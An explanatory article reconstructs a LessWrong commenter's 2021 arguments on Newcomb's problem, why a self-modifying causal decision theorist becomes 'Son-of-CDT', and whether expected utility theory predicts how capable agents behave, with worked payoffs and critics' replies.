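# dxu's early LessWrong comments on decision theory and rationality

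## Who dxu is, and the decision theory behind the comments

dxu is the handle of a pseudonymous commenter on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, and on the Alignment Forum, its sister site for technical research on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend). Readers now know them mostly for defending the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, that alignment is hard. But dxu was already arguing about more abstract matters before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. One was how a rational agent should choose when somebody has predicted its choice. Another was whether expected utility theory, on which a rational agent acts as if maximising the probability-weighted value of outcomes, predicts anything about how capable agents behave.

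dxu's LessWrong profile shows comments and no posts. In many of the comments dxu quotes a few lines from somebody else, objects to them, and asks for a concrete case that would settle the disagreement. Anyone who wants their views has to assemble them from replies of this kind, and some of the replies are not straightforwardly dxu's opinion. At one point in a 2021 debate they warned that they were speaking from their model of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and making claims "which I do not myself necessarily endorse" (nor, they added, reject).

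Dating the comments takes some inference because the LessWrong page *All of dxu's Comments + Replies* prints no dates. Its topics suggest that it runs from about 2023 onward. The Alignment Forum page of the same name is shorter but goes back to the debate between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo in late 2021. The earliest datable comment is on *Can you control the past*, an essay on decision theory that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published in August 2021, so it was written that month or later. Few comments are from 2022. Neither page shows any from before 2021, which is weak evidence that dxu wrote none.

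### Newcomb's problem

Much of the vocabulary in these comments comes from Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Many LessWrong readers know it from Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. A superintelligence called Omega sets two boxes in front of you and leaves. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only box B. Omega put the million in box B only if it predicted that you would take that box alone, and it has predicted correctly in all 100 games observed so far.

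Suppose, a little less extravagantly, that Omega is right 99% of the time, whichever way people choose. Then the expected winnings, conditional on each act, are:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

The predictor doesn't need to be nearly this accurate. If its accuracy is p, one-boxing has a conditional expectation of 1,000,000p dollars, and two-boxing has 1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p), or 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p. One-boxing has the higher expectation whenever p exceeds 0.5005. This threshold is so close to a coin flip because the prize in box B is a thousand times the prize in box A.

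Two-boxers accept this arithmetic. They argue that Omega has gone, and box B is already full or already empty. If it is empty, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 and taking one gets you nothing. If it is full, taking both gets you $1,001,000 and taking one gets you $1,000,000. Taking both gets you $1,000 more in either case, so philosophers say that two-boxing *dominates*. The argument also works with probabilities. Let q be your probability that box B is full. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of q. The two sides disagree about whether q may change with the choice you are imagining.

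One-boxers famously ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they're so rational. Yudkowsky quotes an answer from the philosopher James Joyce's *Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, in which Rachel takes the extra thousand and Irene refuses it. Rachel admits she would have been better off as the refusing type, but says she envies Irene's options, not her choice. Given her own type, $1,000 was the most Rachel could get, and she took it. Yudkowsky replies that this would be fair if Omega rewarded people for having a certain gene, or for listing their options in English and picking the last alphabetically. But Omega pays anyone who takes only box B, whatever their reasoning, so Rachel was free to make the choice that would have earned her the million. This weakens Rachel's defense but doesn't quite refute it, since she can still insist that the million wasn't there by the time she chose. Yudkowsky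 concedes that he has no knockdown criticism here.

### What each theory holds fixed

To compare two acts, an agent has to imagine performing at least one that it will not perform. It then has to decide which parts of the world stay the same in the imagined case.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal consequences are best in expectation. A CDT agent holds fixed everything its act cannot cause, including the contents of box B, so it takes both boxes. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would lead you to expect the best outcome if you learned you had done it. An EDT agent updates all its beliefs as if it had learned of its act. Taking one box is strong evidence that box B is full, so it takes one box.

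An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. It holds fixed only what does not depend on that output. Omega's prediction depends on the output, because Omega made the prediction by working out what the procedure would return. So if the agent imagines the procedure returning "one box", it must also imagine that Omega predicted this and filled the box.

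With U for the value of an outcome, and the sum running over all outcomes, an agent of each kind picks the act *a* with the highest score:

EDT: Σ P(outcome, given that I do *a*) × U(outcome)

CDT: Σ P(outcome, if an intervention made my act *a*) × U(outcome)

FDT: Σ P(outcome, if an intervention made my procedure's output *a*) × U(outcome)

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares named FDT in their 2017 paper *Functional Decision Theory*, but the main idea already appears in Yudkowsky's 2009 post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. The post gives the example of two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to compute 123 × 456. You know exactly how both machines are built and how they start out, but you haven't done the multiplication. If you learn that the one on Mars displays 56,088, you can conclude at once what the one on Venus displays, before light could travel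 between them. Neither display causes the other, and under the usual rules for causal graphs, complete knowledge of the starting conditions should have made the two displays independent. But you were still unsure of the product, and both displays depend on it. Yudkowsky therefore gives the product its own node in the graph, upstream of both machines, and treats an agent's decision the same way.

The wording "as if setting" matters because no signal travels back to Omega. A version of the prisoner's dilemma from the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, a critic of FDT, shows the same dependence without a predictor. Police have arrested Twinky and her clone. If both confess, each serves five years. If both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. Whatever the clone does, Twinky cuts her sentence by confessing, from one year to none or from ten years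 to five. Two CDT agents therefore confess and serve five years each. An FDT agent reasons that she and her clone run the same procedure, so they will make the same choice. She compares one year with five and stays silent.

EDT agents stay silent as well, which may suggest that FDT is only EDT with more machinery. The standard case for separating them is the smoking lesion. Imagine that a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, and that smoking itself is harmless. Yudkowsky charges that an EDT agent will give up smoking, because to smoke would be bad news about the lesion, even though giving up does nothing for its health. An FDT agent notes that the lesion does not depend on what its procedure returns, holds the lesion fixed, and smokes. (Defenders of EDT often answer that anybody who has noticed the craving has already had the bad news.)

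FDT also has a gap. An agent can use it only if the agent knows which things in the world depend on its procedure's output, and Yudkowsky admitted in 2009 that he had no general way to draw a graph of those dependencies. The graph is easy to draw for two copies of a program, but much harder for a predictor that reasons about the program abstractly, without simulating it exactly, or for a computation that merely correlates with it.

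### Updatelessness and Parfit's hitchhiker

According to Yudkowsky, CDT and EDT agents both lose in a case devised by the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are dying in the desert. A driver who is very good at reading people offers to take you to town if you will pay $1,000 once you get there. You have no money on you, and the driver will take you only if they predict that you'll pay.

Once in town, a CDT agent sees that paying causes nothing good, since the rescue is over, and keeps the money. An EDT agent also keeps the money, because it already knows it is safe and paying would bring no further good news. The driver foresees this and leaves both agents in the desert.

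An agent does better if it never evaluates whether to pay from the standpoint of already being in town. *Updatelessness* means following the policy that looked best before an observation, even when the observation shows that following it will leave you worse off. Say that you value your life at $1,000,000 and the driver is right 99% of the time. Before the driver decides, a policy of paying is worth 0.99 × $999,000, or $989,010, and a policy of not paying is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,000. The updateless agent adopts the policy of paying and hands over the money in town. In a reply to the philosopher William MacAskill's 2019 critique of FDT, Abram Demski gave the criterion as "evaluate expected utility of policies according to the prior". In a much later comment, written after OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, dxu described the updateless agent as one that keeps giving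 weight to some branches of the decision tree after learning that it is not on them. Once you are in town, the branch where the driver left you behind is one of these.

Paying a driver who has saved your life seems decent enough, but the same rule can require a much greater sacrifice. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* presents a case in which you must take one of two boxes, and you know that the left one holds a bomb. The right one is safe but slightly inconvenient to take. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb on the left because it predicted that you would go right. You are the last person in the universe and will never meet a predictor again. FDT recommends taking the left box and burning. Judged in advance, the policy of going left almost never meets a bomb and always avoids the inconvenience, so it is better unless burning to death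 is more than a trillion trillion times as bad as the inconvenience. But the hitchhiker who pays is alive because of the policy, whereas the person facing the bomb gets nothing from it and is there only because the predictor made its one mistake. Whether that difference should count is roughly the question of whether rationality is a property of policies or of acts.

Other objections are meant to show that FDT agents end up worse off. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* describes a government that tortures everyone who accepts FDT. A reply to that post points out that one can invent such a world for any decision theory, and that the claim for FDT covers only "fair" problems such as the hitchhiker. Yudkowsky had given much the same condition in 2009, when he allowed the payoff to depend on which decision you make but not on the algorithm that produced it.

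Some cases outside that boundary are less contrived than the torturing government. A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* proposed a game in which you submit a program to play a prisoner's dilemma against programs that run Yudkowsky's theory and can read your program's code. Mutual cooperation pays 5 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other player gets 0. Each of the other programs has an even chance of meeting one of its own kind or meeting yours. If you submit a CDT program, the others predict that it will defect and that they themselves will all decide alike. Cooperating then earns them 2.5 on average and defecting earns them 1, so they cooperate and your program collects 6. A program of their own kind would have collected 5. Yudkowsky answered that the game falls outside his class of problems, because the other programs respond to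 how yours decides as well as to what it decides. His answer preserves the claim but narrows it, since programs that read one another's code are among the cases he most wanted a theory for.

### Why MIRI studied such cases

People seldom meet anything like Omega, but a computer program easily could. Somebody can copy it, so that it has to deal with its own twin, or read its code and work out what it will do. The program may also be able to rewrite itself, which was Yudkowsky's particular concern in 2008. Even defenders of CDT agree that you should *precommit* to one-boxing if you get the chance before Omega examines you, which means binding yourself in advance to an act you might not otherwise choose. Precommitment is easy for a program with access to its own code, so a two-boxing AI that anticipates Newcomb's problem will rewrite itself to take one box. Its designers would then want to know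 what it turns into when it expects to meet predictors but doesn't know which ones. If the original agent follows CDT, the result is called Son-of-CDT. Yudkowsky wanted a theory that an agent would have no reason to rewrite, a property he called reflective consistency, and he regarded a need for precommitments as a sign that a theory lacked it. MIRI pursued the question as part of agent foundations, its research programme on the mathematics of idealised agents, which covers decision theory and reasoning about logic.

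## Why a causal decision theorist cannot repair itself

dxu argued that a CDT agent that rewrites itself to take one box does so too late to fix the problem. The comment, posted on 1 September 2021, was a reply to a commenter called Dweomite under Carlsmith's essay *Can you control the past*, which had appeared five days earlier. Dweomite had suggested roughly that if a CDT agent would rewrite itself this way, CDT might need only a little foresight, not a replacement.

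Carlsmith rejects CDT because of a case that involves no predictor. You are a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. The authorities make a perfect copy of you, move it far away, and show both of you the same inputs. Each of you can send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000. A CDT agent takes the $1,000, because nothing it does can influence the copy in time. But your copy will do whatever you do, so you will either both get $1,000,000 or both get $1,000. Carlsmith thinks this argument for sending the million works equally well before and after the copying, so he isn't recommending a commitment that will seem foolish later. He is much less sure what should replace CDT. He suspects that under a good theory, you would follow the policy you would have wanted to commit to if you knew less than you do now, but he finds it unclear how much less.

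Dweomite's answer to that uncertainty was to make the commitments now instead of asking what you should have committed to. They imagined two firm believers in CDT, Alice and Bob, discussing Newcomb's problem. Both agree that two-boxing is correct if the problem takes you by surprise, and that you should precommit to one-boxing if you get the chance. Alice suggests that they precommit at once, just in case. Bob replies that they will probably never meet this exact problem, so they should precommit for the whole class of such problems. Defining that class takes a lot of mathematics, and they end up with something that looks much like MIRI's decision theory without ever having doubted CDT. Dweomite wasn't confident that MIRI's reasoning was that simple.

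dxu replied that Alice and Bob would get Son-of-CDT instead, which "continues to neglect correlations that existed prior to self-modification". They would take one box only if Omega made its prediction after their conversation. If Omega had made it earlier, they would still take both boxes, even if Omega could foresee how the conversation would end. dxu did not find this behaviour particularly sane. They concluded that a CDT agent can't fix itself, because it was "born with too dumb of a prior" and rewriting its code doesn't make up for that.

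### Rewriting yourself at 7pm

dxu's comment is short and leaves some of the steps to the reader. Suppose that a CDT agent can rewrite its own code at 7pm and expects to face Newcomb's problem at 9pm. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A CDT agent judges every act by what the act causes, and rewriting its code is an act like any other.
2. A rewrite at 7pm can affect a prediction that Omega makes at 8pm. It cannot affect a prediction that Omega made at 6pm.
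3. When the agent compares possible successors, it therefore treats the contents of box B as open if Omega predicts at 8pm, and as fixed if Omega predicted at 6pm.
4. If the contents are fixed, a successor that takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than a successor that takes one.
5. So the agent writes a successor that takes one box when the prediction came after 7pm and both boxes when it came before.
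6. An Omega that reads the original code at 6pm can work out the rewrite and the choice that follows from it. It leaves box B empty.

If Omega is right 99% of the time and predicts at 8pm, a one-boxing successor is worth $990,000 and a two-boxing successor $11,000, so the agent gains $979,000 by making itself a one-boxer. If Omega predicts at 6pm instead, the agent writes a two-boxing successor to get the extra $1,000, however likely it thinks box B is to be full. But agents that do this get $979,000 less on average than agents that were one-boxers all along.

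At 7pm the agent can work out that box B is almost certainly empty, and why. It still has no reason to write a one-boxing successor, because by its reasoning that successor would get an empty box and miss out on the thousand. This is presumably what dxu meant by blaming the prior. The agent is wrong about what its choices can affect, and it uses the same assumption to choose its repairs.

The time of the rewrite matters only because it usually determines whether the rewrite can affect the prediction. If Omega copies the code at 6pm, before the rewrite, but doesn't look at the copy until 8pm, after the rewrite, the prediction still doesn't depend on the rewrite, and Son-of-CDT takes both boxes. Carlsmith's twins are in the same position if each can rewrite itself after the copying. Neither twin's rewrite can cause the other's, so each writes a successor that takes the $1,000.

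Yudkowsky had made the argument twelve years earlier. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* he wrote that a CDT agent that can modify itself turns into a "crippled and inelegant" version of timeless decision theory, FDT's predecessor. In the comments, he gave the example of an agent that rewrites itself at 7pm but still two-boxes against an Omega that saw its code at 6:59. A commenter objected that this Omega would foresee the rewrite, so the agent had no motive to make an exception for earlier predictions. Yudkowsky answered that the motive was the extra thousand dollars. An agent swayed by what Omega already knew would not be following CDT, and would have taken one box without rewriting itself.

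The commenter then raised a better objection: standard CDT doesn't cover self-modification, so the result depends on how one adds it. They had been assuming that the old algorithm chooses a new one without dictating what the new one does in particular cases. Under that restriction, dxu's conclusion can fail. Suppose the agent can only keep CDT or become a one-boxer in every case. It expects one-boxing to gain it $979,000 in each problem where the prediction comes after the switch and to lose it $1,000 in each problem where the prediction came before. It will therefore switch unless it expects the earlier predictions to outnumber the later ones by more than 979 to 1, and as a side effect it will also collect the million from the 6pm Omega. But an agent that can write any program it likes doesn't have this restriction and can easily add an exception for earlier predictions.

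The agent in this example is only an hour late, but in another of Carlsmith's cases nobody could have acted early enough. Omega is your long-dead great-grandfather, who predicted people correctly about 80% of the time and left the two boxes in the attic for you to open on your 18th birthday. The expected winnings are $800,000 for people who take one box and $201,000 for people who take both. If you follow CDT, you can read about Newcomb's problem at 17, resolve to be a one-boxer from then on, and still take both boxes a year later. Carlsmith admits, though, that this version strengthens his own intuition in favour of two-boxing, since it seems odd to leave $1,000 in the attic because of a dead man's guess.

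All of these cases assume that the prediction depends on what the agent decides. MacAskill points out in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that a predictor could instead just ask where you come from, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. He thinks most ways of predicting people are more like this than like running their decision procedure, so FDT would recommend two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem. Demski suggested to him that FDT's defenders could accept this. MacAskill replied that the theory would then lose much of its appeal, since the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. If he is right about how most predictions are made, FDT and Son-of-CDT will act alike much of the time, and dxu's complaint applies only where the prediction depends on the decision itself.

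### Other comments under the essay

In a separate comment, Dweomite objected to this whole style of reasoning. Suppose both twins have defected. They are deterministic programs, so "if you had cooperated, you would have received a million" assumes a contradiction, from which anything follows. One could equally prove that you would have received nothing. Dweomite also doubted that anybody knew how to write these scenarios faithfully as source code. dxu's argument can avoid this objection because it doesn't depend on what the CDT agent would have got by choosing differently. One can compare a program that starts out with CDT to one that is a one-boxer from the start, and have the predictor run each program's 6pm code through to 9pm before it fills the box. The CDT program leaves with $1,000 and the one-boxer with $1,000,000. This comparison would be easy to program, but it wouldn't settle whether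 the CDT program had chosen irrationally.

Vladimir Nesov, who worked on updateless decision theory, agreed with dxu about how Son-of-CDT behaves and suggested explaining it by thinking of a CDT agent as caring only about things in its causal future. As time passes, more of the world drops out of that future, and the agent becomes "numb" to it. Rewriting itself stops the agent from losing more values, but it has no wish to recover those it has already lost, because it now considers them worthless. This explanation fits Carlsmith's twins well if the original cares about what happens where its copy lives. It fits Newcomb's problem less well, because the million dollars, if it is there, lies in the agent's future, and the agent wants it as much as anyone does but doesn't treat the filling of the box as something at stake in its choice.

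### Whether CDT's defenders need to answer

Many philosophers would grant most of this and deny that it is a problem for CDT. MacAskill's case against FDT rests on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. An agent that is certain of the state of the world and of each act's payoff should choose the act with the highest payoff. FDT violates the principle in his bomb case, where the agent can see the bomb and still takes the box containing it. But the principle doesn't apply to the choice at 9pm, because the agent can't see into box B. Somebody could accept Guaranteed Payoffs and agree with dxu that two-boxing against the 6pm Omega is foolish. An EDT agent behaves this way, taking one box when box B is opaque and both when it is transparent.

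The principle does count against agents who pay up after the fact, such as Parfit's hitchhiker. In 2025 Jan Betley asked Carlsmith whether a real precommitment removes the conflict. If you bound yourself in the desert, you make no decision in town, so you can't make a bad one. Carlsmith found the framing useful but noted that a commitment often leaves you a choice, as a promise does. He agreed that you avoid the violation when the commitment removes the choice, at least if you have "actually already made the commitment in question". The CDT agent that rewrites itself at 7pm had made no commitment at 6pm, so Betley's suggestion doesn't help it with the earlier prediction.

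MacAskill's own proposal is closer to dxu's subject. Under what he calls global CDT, one evaluates acts, characters, rules and anything else by their causal consequences. Defecting can then be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. In the 7pm case, global CDT implies that the best disposition to have had at 6pm was a one-boxing one, because Omega read it and filled the box accordingly, that the best program to write at 7pm is Son-of-CDT, and that the best act at 9pm is to take both boxes. This is compatible with what dxu wrote, since the agent does the right thing at every step but never acquires the right disposition before Omega reads it.

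MacAskill doesn't count this against CDT as a standard for judging acts. He points out that checkmate decides who has won a game of chess, but a player who thinks about nothing except checkmate will play badly. The critic who in 2026 imagined a government torturing FDT's adherents makes much the same distinction, arguing that decision theory is about which choices are sensible and that how to program an AI is a different question. Both dispute whether failing to get the million from the 6pm prediction is irrational, but neither describes a way for a CDT agent to get it.

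Demski's reply to MacAskill partly explains why the two sides keep talking past each other. Demski holds that anyone who states a decision problem should also be able to say how agents come to be in it, and should score agents over that whole process. One-boxers win easily if the process starts before Omega reads the code, but no program does better than Son-of-CDT if it starts at 7pm, with the box already filled or empty. dxu talks about how the agent was "born", and so starts the process as early as possible. A defender of CDT can ask why an agent should care about a score that includes the part of the evening it can no longer influence.

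### Schwarz's counterexamples

Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, accepts that you should bind yourself to one-boxing if you know what is coming and Omega hasn't yet made its prediction. He adds that this would turn your later self into an automaton that carries out the plan, so you wouldn't be *deciding* to take one box. But he doubts that agents should bind themselves in advance to one-box in every Newcomb problem they might meet, because of a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. You face a transparent box with $1,000 and an opaque one, and a demon has tried to find out what you would do in the *original* problem. She put $1 million in the opaque box if she concluded that you would take both boxes there, and left it empty if she concluded that you would take one.

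Everybody takes both boxes in the Revenge. If the demon never errs, a committed one-boxer gets $1,000 there and a committed two-boxer gets $1,001,000. In the original problem, the one-boxer gets $1,000,000 and the two-boxer gets $1,000. If you are equally likely to meet either problem, the two-boxer averages $500 more. A one-boxing disposition earns more on average only if the original is more likely, though a probability of 50.03% is enough.

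One of Schwarz's readers objected that Newcomb's problems are common in ordinary life and Revenges are rare, since people constantly judge your character to decide whether to trust you and hardly ever reward you for being untrustworthy. Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity, morality and their reputation, so fewer real situations have the structure of Newcomb's problem. The Revenge is a reason to doubt an assumption dxu and Dweomite shared, that a CDT agent gains by rewriting itself at all. It gives the agent no control over predictions that somebody has already made.

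A case in *On Functional Decision Theory*, where Schwarz published objections from his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, is stronger evidence against dxu's verdict. You are deciding whether to have children, and you know that having them would make you miserable. You have reason to believe that your father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you would quite possibly not exist, and you would rather exist miserably than not exist. So FDT tells you to have children. The link between your choice and your father's existed before you did, so it is the kind of correlation that dxu faults Son-of-CDT for neglecting. Yet the agent that neglects it here has the better life. An FDT agent can reply that it is alive partly because of its policy, as the hitchhiker is. But the hitchhiker pays $1,000 to be rescued, whereas this agent gives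 up most of what makes being alive worthwhile. It is therefore harder to call Son-of-CDT "not particularly sane" in this case than in Newcomb's problem.

Schwarz also suggests changing what agents want rather than their decision theory. If Twinky cares about her clone's prison sentence as much as her own, she minimises the total. If the clone stays silent, the total is two years if Twinky also stays silent and ten if she confesses; if the clone confesses, it is ten either way. A CDT agent with these values therefore has a reason to stay silent and no reason to confess. This is how Schwarz would build an agent to succeed in a world like ours. He concedes that it would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but thinks that such a situation "practically never arises".

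An engineer or evolution can install such values before any predictor comes along. But a CDT agent choosing its own values at 7pm has no more reason to start caring about its clone for the sake of a 6pm prediction than it had to become a one-boxer. So Schwarz's proposal is consistent with dxu's claim that a CDT agent can't fix *itself*, but it makes the claim less alarming, since someone else might fix the agent.

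### A commitment with no starting date

Elias Schmied's post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) comes closest to reviving Dweomite's idea. Schmied invites the reader to make one "great commitment" on the spot, to always do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. He argues that anyone who does so will act as an FDT agent would, without having to believe that a choice can control the past or that paying the driver is rational in the ordinary sense. He regards the commitment as tautologically good.

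dxu's argument shows why a CDT agent would not prefer the great commitment. The agent can make a narrower commitment that covers only future predictions, and it calculates that this earns $1,000 more in every case where Omega has already made its prediction. To prefer the great commitment, it would have to value having been a certain kind of agent before it made any commitment, and CDT gives it no reason to.

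Schmied addresses Son-of-CDT in a footnote. He thinks humans face essentially no such problem, because nobody has been predicting their earlier selves accurately enough for it to matter. A predictor would have to distinguish somebody who was going to make the great commitment from somebody who was going to adopt FDT, and those two people are nearly identical. This is a real answer to dxu for people, but not for a program whose code somebody copied last week, because anyone with the copy can still run the program's earlier self.

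## Whether expected utility theory predicts how capable agents behave

Probably in November 2021, about two months after the exchange on Son-of-CDT, dxu wrote three comments on a broader question, whether expected utility theory tells you anything you could check about a capable agent. The comments are under the second log in *2021 MIRI Conversations*, a series of chat logs that Rob Bensinger edited and posted for MIRI. In that log, from 14 September, Ngo and Yudkowsky continue a debate they had begun the week before. MIRI (2021) posted a later instalment on 22 November, so the second log was public by then, and dxu's comments probably date from around the same time.

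Much of the log concerns what Yudkowsky calls consequentialism, which roughly means choosing actions because they lead to a particular outcome. Yudkowsky and Ngo both think that a highly consequentialist AI would be very dangerous. Yudkowsky expects that as AIs become more capable, they will become more consequentialist, and he regards expected utility theory as the more technical version of the same idea. Ngo suspects that Yudkowsky may be wrong about this in some way, but mostly asks him to explain the idea better.

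Ngo asked whether the predictive successes of economics were important evidence for expected utility theory. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo space programme was much deeper evidence. People didn't evolve to fly in space, yet they got to the Moon. He took this to mean that the structure behind goal-directed behaviour is simple, since simple patterns carry over to situations very unlike the ones that produced them. Ngo brought up the instinct not to kill, which people don't seem to treat as a means to anything. Yudkowsky answered that people often fail to notice their own consequentialist structure. He may be right, but if the theory can account for both the Moon landing and a taboo on killing, it is hard to say what behaviour it rules out.

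Ngo also cited recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself better at making itself better, as a powerful idea that mattered less than expected. Yudkowsky's early writings had stressed it, but deep learning then produced powerful systems without it. Yudkowsky replied that his argument had been correct about its subject, and that something else had happened first. Ngo pointed out that such an argument is still misleading if it relies on the unstated assumption that nothing else will happen first, and Yudkowsky agreed. By the same reasoning, expected utility theory could be right about ideal agents and still be of little use for predicting how the AI systems that people build first will behave.

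### A prediction about bacteria

In a comment on the log, the alignment researcher John Wentworth sided with Yudkowsky. He wrote that some theories generalise to many new cases and make "nontrivial predictions" there, and that one can learn to recognise these theories. dxu asked what he meant by nontrivial predictions, and how much they should count compared with a theory's elegance.

Wentworth answered with the example of a bacterium, which needs resources such as energy (ATP), amino acids and membrane lipids. It can often turn resource A into B and B into A, because some environments are rich in one and some in the other. Running both reactions at once would waste energy, so he expects the cell to suppress one of them. Utility theory extends this to any number of reactions. It predicts that at any moment you can assign each metabolite a value such that the cell suppresses every reaction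 whose ingredients are worth more than its products.

The prediction can fail, as a simple case shows. Suppose that turning A into B uses up one ATP and turning B into A uses none. If the cell promotes both reactions, the values must satisfy:

v(A) + v(ATP) ≤ v(B)

v(B) ≤ v(A)

Together these give v(ATP) ≤ 0, so energy would have to be worthless to the cell. The same happens with longer loops that use something up and return everything else unchanged. A biologist who knew which reactions a cell was promoting could therefore discover that no positive values fit.

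So far the argument covers utility but not probability. To add probabilities, Wentworth turned to stored resources such as fat. The value of a store should be a weighted sum of what it would be worth in the different environments that might come next, with the same weights for every resource. If a unit of fat would be worth 10 in a famine and 1 in a time of plenty, and the organism now treats it as worth 2.8, it is giving famine a weight of 0.2. This alone doesn't test the theory, since some weight will fit any value between 1 and 10. But if a unit of stored sugar would be worth 6 in a famine and 1 in plenty, the organism should now treat it as worth 2.0, because the weight on famine has to be the same.

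Wentworth had seen no experimental results either way, so he offered these as predictions. He expected some exceptions, mostly in signalling, where cells burn energy to hold a concentration steady or to respond quickly. If a cell seemed to be wasting resources, he expected biologists to find that it was doing something useful that nobody had understood yet. Another commenter complained that this sounded like a way to explain away failed predictions. Wentworth replied that the existence of a hidden use was also a prediction. If biologists examined the anomaly and found nothing new, he said, that would be "a very big strike against expected utility theory".

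This is a real test, though it leaves open how long biologists should search for a hidden function before giving up. Even a successful result would support less than Yudkowsky needs. Wentworth himself thinks coherent preferences and consequentialism can each occur without the other. A system with plenty of resources can reach its goal while wasting a lot of them, and a bacterium can waste nothing without planning.

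### Noether's theorem

dxu thought that some theories don't need this kind of support. Writing explicitly "from my (dxu's) perspective", dxu argued that a theory can be so deep that once you understand it, you can no longer coherently imagine a world in which it is false.

Their main example is the conservation of energy. Somebody who has never heard of Noether's theorem may think they can imagine a universe exactly like ours in which energy sometimes appears from nothing. The theorem, which the mathematician Emmy Noether published in 1918, links conserved quantities to symmetries in the laws of physics. The symmetry behind energy is that the laws are the same at all times. For a particle of mass m moving along a line with velocity v, in a potential V that may depend on both its position x and the time t, the energy is:

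E = ½mv² + V(x, t)

Its rate of change is:

dE/dt = v × (m × dv/dt + ∂V/∂x) + ∂V/∂t

Newton's second law makes the bracket zero, because the force on the particle is −∂V/∂x. Only ∂V/∂t remains, so the energy stays constant if the potential doesn't change with time. Suppose gravity did change, pulling on each kilogram with 9 newtons on Mondays and 10 on Tuesdays. You could lift a kilogram by a metre on Monday using 9 joules and get 10 back by dropping it on Tuesday. Energy would appear from nothing, but only because the laws had changed overnight, and a universe with such laws would differ from ours.

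dxu treats the second law of thermodynamics in the same way. Entropy increases because the universe began in a state of very low entropy and has no matching condition at its end. Once you see this, dxu argues, you can't imagine a universe that starts out like ours but doesn't obey the second law.

dxu called it incoherent to keep the premises and drop the conclusion, though a universe whose laws vary with time is imaginable. They didn't claim infinite certainty about thermodynamics, and said they would change their mind if someone found a flaw in the derivation or showed that the laws of physics lack the properties it starts from. They wanted critics of Yudkowsky's theories to argue in the same way. For example, someone who thinks that evolution is a poor guide to AI should name the relevant aspect of evolution, show where AI differs, and explain why the difference undermines a particular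 conclusion. dxu thought that Ngo's questions about advance predictions looked like an attempt to avoid this work.

All this shows that theories of this kind exist, but not that expected utility theory is one of them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern did prove in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences satisfy a few conditions will choose as if it were maximising expected utility. For example, the agent must be able to compare any two options, and its preferences must never run in a circle. For these conditions to support the theory as time symmetry supports conservation of energy, capable agents would have to satisfy them. Yudkowsky thinks they do because people can use a series of trades to take money from an agent that violates them. In the log, he suggested that Ngo practise finding such trades a few dozen times.

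The agent's utility function would also have to concern something recognisable, such as the state of the world. Any behaviour maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to that exact behaviour and 0 to any other, so the theorem alone doesn't rule out any behaviour.

Advance predictions are useful for testing these further premises. Physicists trust the conservation of energy partly because they have checked for more than a century that energy doesn't appear from nothing. dxu is right that a shortage of successful predictions wouldn't count against von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, but it would be a reason to doubt that the theorem describes the AI systems in question. Yudkowsky came close to this point in a reply to Ngo, whom he accused of holding probability theory to the standards of Newtonian gravity. He wrote that it would be confused to ask Newton for a valuable object produced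 by calculus as proof that calculus was worthy of predicting the planets. But one can ask how we know that a particular piece of calculus describes how the planets behave.

### Rigour or modesty

In another comment in their own voice, dxu wrote that Ngo's questions seemed "skewed" compared with how they normally thought about the topic. Even supposing Yudkowsky was wrong to find expected utility theory useful, dxu couldn't tell how Ngo thought it would fail. Until they could, they weren't much moved by the question of why the theory hadn't made many successful predictions. They half suspected Ngo of epistemic modesty, the habit of discounting a detailed argument because people with equally confident arguments are so often wrong. But dxu remained unsure, noting that Ngo had denied this.

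Ngo replied that he was defending "epistemic rigour", which would be valuable even to the only person in the world, who would have nobody to defer to but could still fool themselves with a vague theory. He admitted that he had no model of how expected utility theory fails. He thought that most theories that try to unify very different domains are too vague even to be wrong, so arriving at a wrong theory is the hardest part. He compared dxu's request to asking how fluid dynamics is wrong about the economy, where money also flows. He called this comparison an exaggeration, since he does think that consequentialism is an important abstraction. But he argued that expected utility is well defined only in limited, artificial settings, and that outside them it may be only an evocative metaphor. He saw asking for predictions as a way to find out, much like asking somebody to bet.

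He put FDT in roughly the same category. He said it is well defined for exact duplicates, for a nearly perfect predictor, and for a perfect predictor that answers at random in a known share of cases. For example, an Omega that flips a coin 2% of the time is right 99% of the time. He thought FDT relied on vague intuitions once the predictor was closer to human level or the evidence was more like a statistical correlation, which is the gap Yudkowsky had admitted in 2009. Another commenter answered that infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of learning and decision under severe uncertainty, had since made FDT rigorous for at least one class of cases.

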